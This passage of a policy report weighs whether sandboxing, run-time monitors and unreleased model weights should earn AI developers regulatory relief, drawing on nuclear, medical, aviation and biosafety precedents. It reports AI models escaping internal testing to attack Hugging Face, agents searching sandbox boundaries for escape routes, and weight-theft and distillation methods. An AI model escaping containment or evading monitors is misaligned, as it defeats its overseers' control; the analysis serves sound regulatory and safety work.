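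Baran also warned in 2020 that the relief could lead to smaller zones for existing reactors, as Beyond Nuclear International's *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020), an article by a campaign group, reported. The 2023 rule excluded large conventional reactors, but in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to open the framework to all reactor types. Large reactors would presumably still have to justify a smaller zone by calculation, but they lack the small size that made the idea persuasive. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency was aiming to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

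Outside checking may also weaken. The same July package, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use risk calculations to show that a plant change doesn't need prior approval. In slides on the small-reactor framework, Schrader, an NRC emergency-preparedness specialist, notes that the operator is responsible for the justification and that there is no set inspection schedule. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule focusing the advisory committee on novel and safety-significant questions. Scarce experts should arguably spend their time on such questions, but together these changes would leave operators judging more of their own work.

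The framework has no accident record yet. The NRC (2026) approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, only this year.

### A thermostat for medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Under its 2006 edition, manufacturers had to assume that software that could cause a hazard would fail, because nobody can reliably estimate how often an undiscovered bug will cause a failure. A 2015 amendment bases the class on the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards outside the software.

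| Class | Harm that a software failure could still cause | Main records required |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or an acceptable risk | Requirements, system tests, risk management and maintenance |
| B | Non-serious injury | The class A records, plus the software's architecture and tests of its parts and how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The class B records, plus a detailed design of each unit |

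For example, a machine that warms blood before a transfusion uses software to read a temperature sensor and control a heater. Overheating destroys red blood cells, and the damaged blood could kill the patient, so the software starts in class C.

The manufacturer then adds a thermal cut-out, a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit before the blood reaches a dangerous temperature. The strip has no connection to the processor, so the software cannot override it. To reassess the class, the manufacturer assumes the worst software failure, which leaves the heater stuck at full power. The strip still shuts the heater off. If the chance that the strip fails is acceptably low, overheating is no longer a reason to keep the software in class C.

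The software could also fail to heat the blood at all, and a large, fast transfusion of cold blood can dangerously lower a patient's temperature. The cut-out does not prevent this. The class depends on the worst hazard that remains uncontrolled, so the software stays in class C until the manufacturer controls this second hazard too, perhaps with a separate thermometer that sounds an alarm.

The manufacturer chooses the class and records its reasons. In the EU, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products) reviews the evidence for most devices above the lowest risk category. The 2006 edition allowed only outside hardware safeguards to lower the class, but the amendment also accepts independent software and health-care procedures. A nurse who checks the temperature every few minutes is a useful safeguard, but may miss a check when tired, which isn't a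 risk with a metal strip.

The US Food and Drug Administration is stricter. Its 2023 guidance on device software bases the amount of documentation a manufacturer should submit on the risk before any safeguards. The thermal cut-out could therefore reduce the work that the international standard requires without reducing the evidence that the US regulator expects. The stricter approach means more paperwork for the regulator, but it gives the regulator the software's design documents if the cut-out turns out to be faulty.

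When the software changes, the standard requires the manufacturer to check whether the change creates a new hazard or interferes with an existing safeguard. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why this matters. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that prevented dangerous doses. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that an older model had one of the same software errors, but its interlocks had prevented it from harming anyone.

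The software had a good record because of the hardware around it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by running a model inside a closed network for two years without incident, then citing that record as a reason to connect the model to the internet.

### A simple monitor around a complex pilot

Conventional certification of aircraft software depends on tracing the code to written requirements and testing it against them. This works poorly for a neural network, because nobody can yet explain its behaviour causally from its weights. The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 as another route for drones, and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. Under this approach, called run-time assurance, a complex function flies the aircraft while a much simpler system is ready to take over.

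The switching logic works as follows:

1. The complex function issues a command, such as a turn.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's position, speed and other measurements with fixed limits.
3. While the aircraft is within the limits, a switch passes the complex function's commands to the controls.
4. When the aircraft reaches a limit, the switch hands control to a recovery function, which might make a drone brake and hover.
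5. Control can return to the complex function once the aircraft is well inside the limits again. The extra margin stops control from flipping back and forth.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the danger. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second must not cross an airport's boundary, and the recovery function can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. Braking takes *v*²/2*a* = 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If checking and switching can take a second, the drone covers another 20 metres first, and its measured position may be off by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to intervene at least 75 metres from the boundary.

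A developer can now replace the complex function without repeating this calculation, provided the drone's speed and braking stay the same. If the developer raises the top speed to 30 metres per second, the distance grows to 147.5 metres, and the old limit would let the drone cross into the airport. Changes to the aircraft or the monitor should therefore trigger a new review, while changes to the complex function can often go ahead with less scrutiny. This arrangement is attractive for AI products that receive a new model every few months.

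The complex function can go through less demanding certification, while the monitor, switch and recovery function have to meet the standard that the danger calls for. The saving could be considerable, because DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 where failure would have only minor effects. The ASTM standard doesn't grant this relief on its own, because an aviation authority has to accept the method for the aircraft in question.

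The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The design suits this danger unusually well because a computer can calculate the distance to the ground from a terrain map, and pulling up is nearly always right when a crash is seconds away.

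Run-time assurance is less effective against dangers that are hard to measure. A monitor can enforce a minimum altitude with simple arithmetic, but to enforce "do not fly over crowds" it has to recognise a crowd, which may take another neural network. The recovery action also has to be safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. Stopping in mid-air is often an option for a small drone but not for an airliner. And if the monitor and the complex function rely on the same faulty satellite receiver, neither will detect that the aircraft has crossed the boundary and is flying over the runway.

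### Organisms behind walls

EU law regulates the same genetically modified micro-organism differently depending on whether it is contained. Directive 2009/41/EC covers contained use, in which specific measures limit the organism's contact with people and the environment. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release, meaning the intentional introduction of a modified organism into the environment without such measures.

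A laboratory that works with the safest class of modified micro-organism must notify the national authority when it first uses its premises for this purpose. It can then start further projects of the same class without notifying again, as long as it keeps a record of each risk assessment. A company that wants to release a modified organism needs consent, which requires an environmental risk assessment, and the authorities have to inform the public. If the company wants to sell the organism, it also has to monitor the effects, and the first consent lasts at most ten years.

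The directive gives less relief for containment as the organism becomes more dangerous. It divides contained use into four classes, and the upper two require the authority's consent before work begins. An AI regulator could copy this by giving nearly complete relief to a sandboxed chess program and very little to a sandboxed model with advanced hacking skills, since a leak would be far more serious in the second case. The directive also provides for inspections by national authorities. Users must regularly review their containment measures and tell the authority about any change that could significantly affect the risks.

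A 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease showed how containment can fail. The Pirbright site in Surrey, England, housed a public research institute and a vaccine factory run by Merial. Both used live foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The virus was not genetically modified, so it fell under a separate British licensing order for animal pathogens, which also relied on physical barriers to contain the organism.

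In August 2007, cattle on a nearby farm fell ill. The strain matched one that both organisations used, which dated from a 1967 outbreak and no longer circulated among animals. Britain's Health and Safety Executive pieced together a likely route, though it could not prove every step. Waste water from the site could still contain live virus after its first chemical treatment. It then flowed to a second treatment plant through underground pipes that were old, leaky and invaded by tree roots. After heavy rain in July, contaminated water probably reached the surrounding soil, and construction vehicles carried mud from the site onto a road near the farm.

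The disease reached eight farms. Iain Anderson's official review in 2008 put the cost to the government and the livestock industry at almost £150 million. The organisations at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work, but they had not agreed on who would pay. The government department that licensed and inspected the site also funded research there, which gave it mixed incentives. The government later transferred inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

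The laboratories had controlled entry and filtered air, yet the virus probably escaped through a drain. The containment boundary extended to the second treatment plant, because the virus could survive until it got there. The boundary of an AI sandbox similarly includes everywhere its data and commands can reach, such as backups, error logs and the connection engineers use for updates. An inspector who examines only the machine running the model could miss other escape routes.

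### Which AI systems could qualify

The more convincing parts of these schemes share four features: a physical or simple mechanism, a known route to harm, a verifier outside the company, and a new review after relevant changes. These features overlap with the five tests of good collateral, but they also show what a regulator has to know about a danger before relying on a safeguard. The thermal cut-out, for example, works because engineers know that overheated blood is the danger and can measure temperature.

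The hospital's drafting assistant could offer all four for attacks on outside computers. Its lack of a network connection is a simple mechanism, the route for such attacks is well understood, and an inspector could check the machine after any change to its connections. The assistant offers none of the four for wrong doses in discharge letters. Its design, like the blood warmer's, blocks one route to serious harm but leaves another open, so its developer should still have to test the accuracy of its drafts.

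An agent with a payment account could qualify for narrower relief. If the customer's bank refuses any payment above $50 or to a shop outside a fixed list, the bank acts as both monitor and switch. The developer could update the model without a new review of the payment limits, as with the drone's complex function. Failing safely is also easier than in an airliner, because the bank can usually refuse a payment without causing harm. The limits would not restrict what the agent writes in emails or posts online.

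A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to qualify for lighter rules, because no simple instrument measures whether a reply will encourage a vulnerable person's delusion. A second model could monitor the conversation, but only behavioural tests could measure how well it works.

Capable AI agents also pose a problem that none of the four industries faced. Rain got into Pirbright's drains by chance, but an AI agent that is good at breaking into computers could search for a flaw in the boundary, try thousands of approaches and remember which ones came close. A regulator can't estimate the chance of a breakout the way the reactor and drone calculations estimate the chance of an accident if the system is actively trying to escape.

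## Sandboxed deployment as a ground for relief

Even a sandbox that never fails blocks only some harms. Sandboxes differ widely in what they enclose, and every useful one lets something out. A regulator therefore has to know what a sandbox covers before considering how strong it is.

### How a sandbox limits a system

To open a file or contact another computer, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries it out or refuses it. A process sandbox gives the kernel a list of rules for one program, such as "read this folder, write to that one, open no network connections". The kernel refuses any request the rules don't allow, regardless of the program's purpose. A virtual machine separates the program further from the real machine by running it on a simulated computer with its own kernel.

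Developers usually combine several limits:

| Layer | What it does | Harm it can block | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Keeps the program in its own compartment | Damage to other programs on the machine | Damage inside the compartment |
| Read-only data | Lets the program read records but not change them | Altered or deleted records | Disclosure of anything it can read |
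| Network isolation | Allows no connections, or only approved ones | Attacks on outside computers | Misuse of an approved connection |
| List of permitted tools | Refuses any function not on the list | Kinds of action that nobody approved | Harmful use of an approved tool |
| Limits on what leaves | Restricts the destination, amount or form of outgoing data | Large leaks | Harmful content in a permitted form |

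The layers depend on one another. Anthropic advises developers to isolate both files and network, because a gap in one can undermine the other.

A product can be described as sandboxed even though much of it runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for users of its programming agent Claude Code, explains that the agent's built-in sandbox restricts the commands it runs, while its file tools and its connectors to other software run directly on the user's machine. Other set-ups in the guide enclose the whole agent, but the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads still travel to the company that hosts the model. A hospital that used such a set-up would be sending patient records out by design, so a condition for relief has to list which components and data stay inside the sandbox.

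The code that enforces a limit should also be separate from the code it restrains. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user whose every action must go through a trusted gatekeeper. The paper examines four popular open-source assistants that work with a user's files and accounts. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming material. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, even though one of the assistants was built for security and another wraps an existing agent in a protective layer. The paper concludes that well-established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that some of what people want agents to do is insecure by design.

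It also matters who builds the sandbox. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the developer platforms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sandboxing is feasible on all four, but only OpenAI clearly sells it as a finished product. The other three mainly document how customers can build their own. A model supplier should not get relief for a sandbox that its customers may never build, so regulators would have to grant relief for each deployment separately.

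### Harm carried by the output

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes checking each action an agent requests, because a sandbox alone is not enough. A sandbox catches file tampering, network leaks and excessive use of computing power, but not a harmful request that looks legitimate and stays within the permitted scope. For example, an agent with permission to edit a clinic's calendar could cancel all of Monday's appointments without touching anything outside its sandbox.

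Text that people read is a larger gap, because the sandbox controls which computers the system can reach but not what readers do with its advice. If a disconnected medical chatbot tells someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin, that person may die even if every layer in the table works perfectly. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison could also lead to deaths without any layer failing.

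A developer can reduce this harm by narrowing the form of the output. Suppose a system sorts a clinic's incoming messages into one of five queues. Each answer carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, too little to contain a recipe or a persuasive argument. The developer should still test whether the system puts urgent messages in the wrong queue, but tests for dangerous instructions would be pointless. A 300-word letter from the hospital's drafting assistant can contain almost anything, so its content needs testing.

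### What evidence from a sandbox supports

Developers also use sandboxes to test systems before release, and may offer the results as grounds for relief. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues set out how much such results can show. They define a sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI under bounded risk. It has eight parts: the system, its modelled surroundings, the boundary that isolates it, the inputs that testers can vary, the monitors, the means of intervening, the preserved records and the risk that remains. Without the records, a developer might contain a system perfectly but be unable to prove it afterwards.

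The paper distinguishes five overlapping archetypes:

- simulations
- digital twins, which are virtual models linked to real equipment by data
- security test environments, where testers stage attacks and faults
- regulatory sandboxes
- interactive environments where agents use tools and websites

Combining them can fill gaps in the evidence, but each link between them also gives data or commands a new route across the boundary.

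The paper then names fifteen dimensions on which to judge the evidence. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Running the tests | Control over scenarios, portability of scenarios to other tools, reproducibility, scalability |
| Realism | Sensors and surroundings, timing, networks, physical machinery, use of real hardware and software, match between test and real-world results |
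| Security | Containment, staged attacks and faults |
| Review | Observability, openness to audit, governance records |

No claim needs all fifteen. For a claim *D*, the assessor lists the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim, and calls this set Rel(*D*). Each dimension *d* in the set gets a grade *e*(*d*) of absent, weak, moderate or strong, and unclear evidence counts as absent. The support for the claim, *L*(*D*), can be no stronger than the lowest grade:

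*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*).

One of the paper's four worked examples concerns an agent that does well on practice tasks. The tasks come from WebArena, a set of web applications that testers host themselves, and ToolSandbox, which supplies tools whose state changes as the agent uses them. The developer claims that the agent can safely use people's real accounts. The assessment goes as follows:

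1. Observability and reproducibility are strong, provided the testers keep complete records of each run and fix the version of every task.
2. Evidence from staged attacks is weak if the tests leave out hostile content that the agent might encounter.
3. Evidence about real consequences is weak if the tests leave out actions that nobody can undo.
4. Evidence of containment is absent, because nobody has shown that permission checks limit what the agent can do with a real account.
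5. The lowest grade is "absent", so the results do not support the claim.

Ten thousand more practice tasks would not show whether the permission checks work. The developer can either test those checks or claim only that the agent completes these tasks with these tools.

The grades are the researchers' own judgements about a hypothetical set of tests, and they ran no new experiment. They also describe the rule as a cap on what a developer may claim, not an estimate of the probability of safety. The two differ because a claim can be less likely to hold than any single condition it depends on. If it depends on five independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

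Permanent sandboxing makes the evidence easier to produce. An inspector can test the hospital assistant's boundary on the machine where the assistant will run, whereas the agent in the example practised in one environment and would work in another. A claim about attacks on outside computers also depends less on how the assistant behaves. Singh and colleagues accept similar reasoning for a monitor that overrides an untrusted model. They let an assessor leave out evidence about the model's perception if the safety argument doesn't depend on it, but the monitor still needs evidence of its own.

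### How much usefulness survives isolation

Isolation adds little computing overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox that adds about five milliseconds to a program's startup and has no measurable effect on the speed of a common database. According to *Before the Tool Call*, one commercial service starts a small virtual machine in about 150 milliseconds.

Lost access is a greater drawback. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the temporary compartment in which its chatbot runs code. The chatbot can do little damage there, but "the ceiling on what Claude can do" is also low, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) rates sandboxing high on security but only medium on autonomy and usability. It also rates human approval of actions high on security, but approval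 allows less autonomy and causes more delay. These ratings are qualitative, and how much a sandbox limits an agent depends heavily on the task. An assistant that drafts text loses little without the internet, but an agent that books travel cannot do its job.

Isolation can also make a product more convenient. Claude Code used to ask permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. After Anthropic added a sandbox that blocked the network by default and allowed changes only inside the user's workspace, permission requests fell by 84%. The company now says that strict isolation lets users relax oversight. Regulatory relief would offer developers the same trade, although Claude Code users mostly risk their own files.

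Developers may change a sandbox's boundary after launch to fix practical problems. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the control loop had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the code. That may well be right, but an exemption based on the original design would no longer have matched the product.

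Customers also push developers to give AI systems more access. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with access to its users' files, email and calendars, became the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub within five months of its first code release. Its popularity shows how much people value access, but not how a developer would behave if granting that access could mean losing a regulatory exemption.

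Relief would sometimes be too small to keep a developer from connecting a sandboxed product to the web. If the connection would bring in $3 million a year, relief worth $400,000 will not prevent it, but it could if the connection were worth only $300,000. Most of the relief would probably go to products that lose little from isolation and might have stayed isolated anyway. Relief for those products would still avoid unnecessary oversight, but the argument that relief would lead developers to choose safer designs would be weaker.

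### Systems used only inside their developer

A sandbox restricts what a system can reach, so limiting a system's use to its developer's employees does not by itself sandbox it. This limit does reduce some risks, such as misuse by anonymous customers, because the public cannot use the system and the company knows who its users are and controls the computers it runs on.

Internal AI systems can often have more access than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Anthropic says that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as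 a result.

An internal system can also affect the public through the work it produces. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and another that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A flaw in that code or research could reach the public in the next product. The virus at Pirbright probably escaped in a similar way, through the drains of a laboratory with controlled doors.

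Regulators may not notice, because internal use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or outside research. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying a noncompliant system, but it defines deployment as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the prohibition would never apply to a purely internal system. Laws in California and New York require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but regulators cannot independently verify the summaries.

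*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers it plausible that companies could use internal systems with little scrutiny, but finds no public evidence either way. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn rule could burden legitimate research. A regulator could avoid both problems by basing relief on what a system can reach rather than who uses it. An internal tool that only summarises documents could qualify for the same relief as the hospital's assistant, while an agent that changes code and starts training runs could not.

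### Layers and physical barriers

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, weakens the assumption that a software boundary will hold. With their safeguards disabled, both models compromised a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run.

Supporters of sandboxing reply that a boundary need not consist of software alone. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a containment system for models that could threaten humanity. It has four layers:

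1. **Software.** A small supervisor program handles every exchange between the model and outside devices. It is simple enough that engineers could try to prove mathematically that it has no common bugs.
2. **Chips.** The supervisor runs on separate processor cores with their own memory, and no wiring lets the model's cores reach that memory.
3. **Physical controls.** Electromechanical switches can disconnect the network cables. As a last resort, operators can flood the data centre.
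4. **Law.** Regulations set the specification and require potentially dangerous models to run on such machines.

Operators can tighten the isolation in stages. At one stage, the model loses all outside connections, but its processors stay on so the supervisor can examine its memory. Important decisions require a vote among several administrators, so no single employee can loosen the isolation.

Leaving out a physical connection addresses the worry about software skill well, because a model can't create a wire by programming. But *Guillotine* is a design that would need specially made chips. In its normal mode, the model still receives requests and sends answers, and either the administrators or a misbehaviour detector must decide when to restrict it. The design assumes that the detector is trustworthy without specifying how it works, so part of the protection still depends on judging the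 model's behaviour.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. Adding a 0.1% chance that a single cause defeats all three, such as a mistake in software they share, raises the total to about one in a thousand. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk. Replacing one software layer with a physical switch could reduce it greatly, provided the switch does not rely on the same software.

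### Sandboxes as collateral

The five tests of good collateral separate three systems that a developer might describe as contained:

| Test | Disconnected hospital assistant | Coding agent in a software sandbox run by its developer | Research agent used inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider observe the limit? | Yes, by tracing the machine's connections | Partly, with access to the code and current settings | Only if the developer reveals the system |
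| Does someone else control it? | Yes, the hospital | No | No |
| Can a regulator act at once if it lapses? | Yes, and staff can write letters themselves | Yes, with disruption to customers | Only after learning of the lapse |
| Does it hold when the model misbehaves? | Yes, if no route out exists | Less reliably as models get better at attacking software | Hardly, if the agent can change the code around it |
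| Can someone check it after each change? | Yes, because connections change rarely | Only with frequent automatic checks | Rarely, because the system changes continuously |

A software sandbox can be easier to observe than the table suggests. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can examine it. But strong isolation can hide what happens inside. When companies considered using Claude Cowork, their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A regulator could require the developer to send records to an independent party while the system runs, rather than rely on logs the developer supplies after a failure.

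Rechecking also takes more than reading a settings file. Anthropic's guide warns users of one of its sandboxes not to assume that their settings loaded just because it started normally. An inspector should try a forbidden connection and confirm that the sandbox blocks it, or obtain a hardware-signed record of which software is running.

The hospital assistant's developer could reasonably skip nearly all tests for attacks on outside computers. The coding agent should get less relief. Its developer might skip some routine tests but repeat the main ones whenever the model's hacking skills improve. The research agent should get no relief for being internal, since its developer could give it access to another system at any time without anyone outside the company knowing.

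## Keeping model weights unreleased as a ground for relief

A sandbox limits what a running system can reach, but anyone who obtains the model's weights can start a new copy outside the sandbox and every other boundary the developer built. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, which limits who can run the system. Supporters of relief for these models can therefore argue that withholding the weights protects all the other safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.

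### What publication changes

Requests to a closed model are usually processed on computers that the developer controls. The developer can check the request, filter the answer, keep a record and close the account if the customer seems to be planning an attack. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip all of these steps by running the model on their own machine, and the developer never learns what they asked.

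A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the chance to correct a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If testers find that a closed model gives real help with making a weapon, the developer can change it for every customer that week. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version, and the people most likely to misuse the model will keep the old one.

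Trained refusals also become unreliable once a model's weights are published. Anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken them by accident while fine-tuning a model for something harmless. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still reduce the risks, but only at well-chosen chokepoints, because the developer no longer controls the weights.

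Yet publishing a model's weights makes some safe designs easier. The hospital's drafting assistant runs on a disconnected machine inside the hospital, and the hospital can simply install an open-weight model there. The developer of a closed model must either run the model on its own servers, which means patient records leave the hospital, or install a copy of the weights in a building it doesn't guard. If a regulator required both isolation and private weights, each condition could make the other harder to meet.

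### What withholding does not stop

Most people who misuse a closed model don't need its weights, because the developer sells them access. Anthropic (2026) described cases of people misusing its Claude models in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. In cyberattacks, it was less concerned about AI inventing new exploits than about attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The cases still support withholding weights, because Anthropic could observe them only when requests passed through its service, and nobody could compile a similar list for a model that people run on their own computers.

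Keeping weights unreleased doesn't contain the developer's own copy of the model either. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing, so no outsider had needed to obtain the weights.

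Private weights are an odd structural property because they limit what other people can do with the model but hardly limit the model itself. They are valuable mainly because they leave filters, monitoring and recall under the control of a company that a regulator can reach. If the company doesn't use those tools, the public gains little from its having them.

### Unreleased weights and secured weights

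A company can decline to publish its weights and still protect them badly. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A thief needs only one method to work, so strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

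RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers making completely untargeted attempts | Multifactor login and basic encryption of the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights stored only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
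| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

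The hardware limit at level 4 relies on weights being much larger than answers. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, the theft takes 231 days, long enough that someone may well notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others believed they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use.

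The latest public evidence is a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, relayed by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither was fully at level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed the description because RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the report.

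Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal's description of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers its security inadequate for its more capable models. Its current safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and it believes that no leading developer can stop them. Admissions against a company's interest are usually credible, so the disagreement seems to be over whether the companies have fully reached level 3, not whether they have passed it.

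Level 5 is further away. RAND called it impossible in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, places it beyond the current best practice of leading developers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want work to start now so that Level 5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029.

Better security also slows companies down. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could delay new models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should therefore stop treating security at these companies as a private business decision. Relief could give companies a commercial reason to accept the delay, but only if they had to meet a security requirement to get it. If they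 only had to keep their weights unreleased, a level 1 company would get the same relief as a level 4 one.

Companies currently choose their own security targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, quotes the security standard that Anthropic applies to its stronger models and gives the company a score of 10% for setting measurable containment thresholds. RAND offers its security levels as a rough guide, not a complete standard, so a regulator couldn't simply copy them into law. An exemption would have to name the attackers that a company must be able to stop, and an inspector would have to test whether it could.

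Securing a model's weights, even perfectly, does not protect the know-how used to train it. In a follow-up report in July 2026, RAND listed 44 ways to steal "algorithmic insights", the discoveries that make training work. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents. A rival that had them could train a similar model, though it would still need data and a great deal of computing power.

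### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's skills by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

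A leading model's answers can cost far less than its training did. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words), a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000, while RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. The student model's developer still has to pay for its own computing. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and works best for passing on selected skills.

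The main official account is a September 2026 advisory in which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services, used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, and ran software that switched to another route if one closed.

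Accounts differ on how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A count of extracted tokens doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September of that year.

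This disagreement matters little for regulatory relief, because both sides accept that distillation passes some capability to rivals even while the weights stay private. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

Developers can make distillation harder. The agencies advise them to look for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers can harm honest customers, since a hospital flagged by mistake would receive deliberately worse answers without knowing it. A regulator could reasonably ask a closed developer to detect distillation, but shouldn't treat private weights as proof that the developer has prevented it.

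### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act gives relief for the opposite choice. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it meets these conditions:

1. It releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it.
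2. It publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use.
3. It doesn't charge for the model, which the European Commission treats as part of being free and open-source.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source systems built for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications, are not exempt from the duties for that use.

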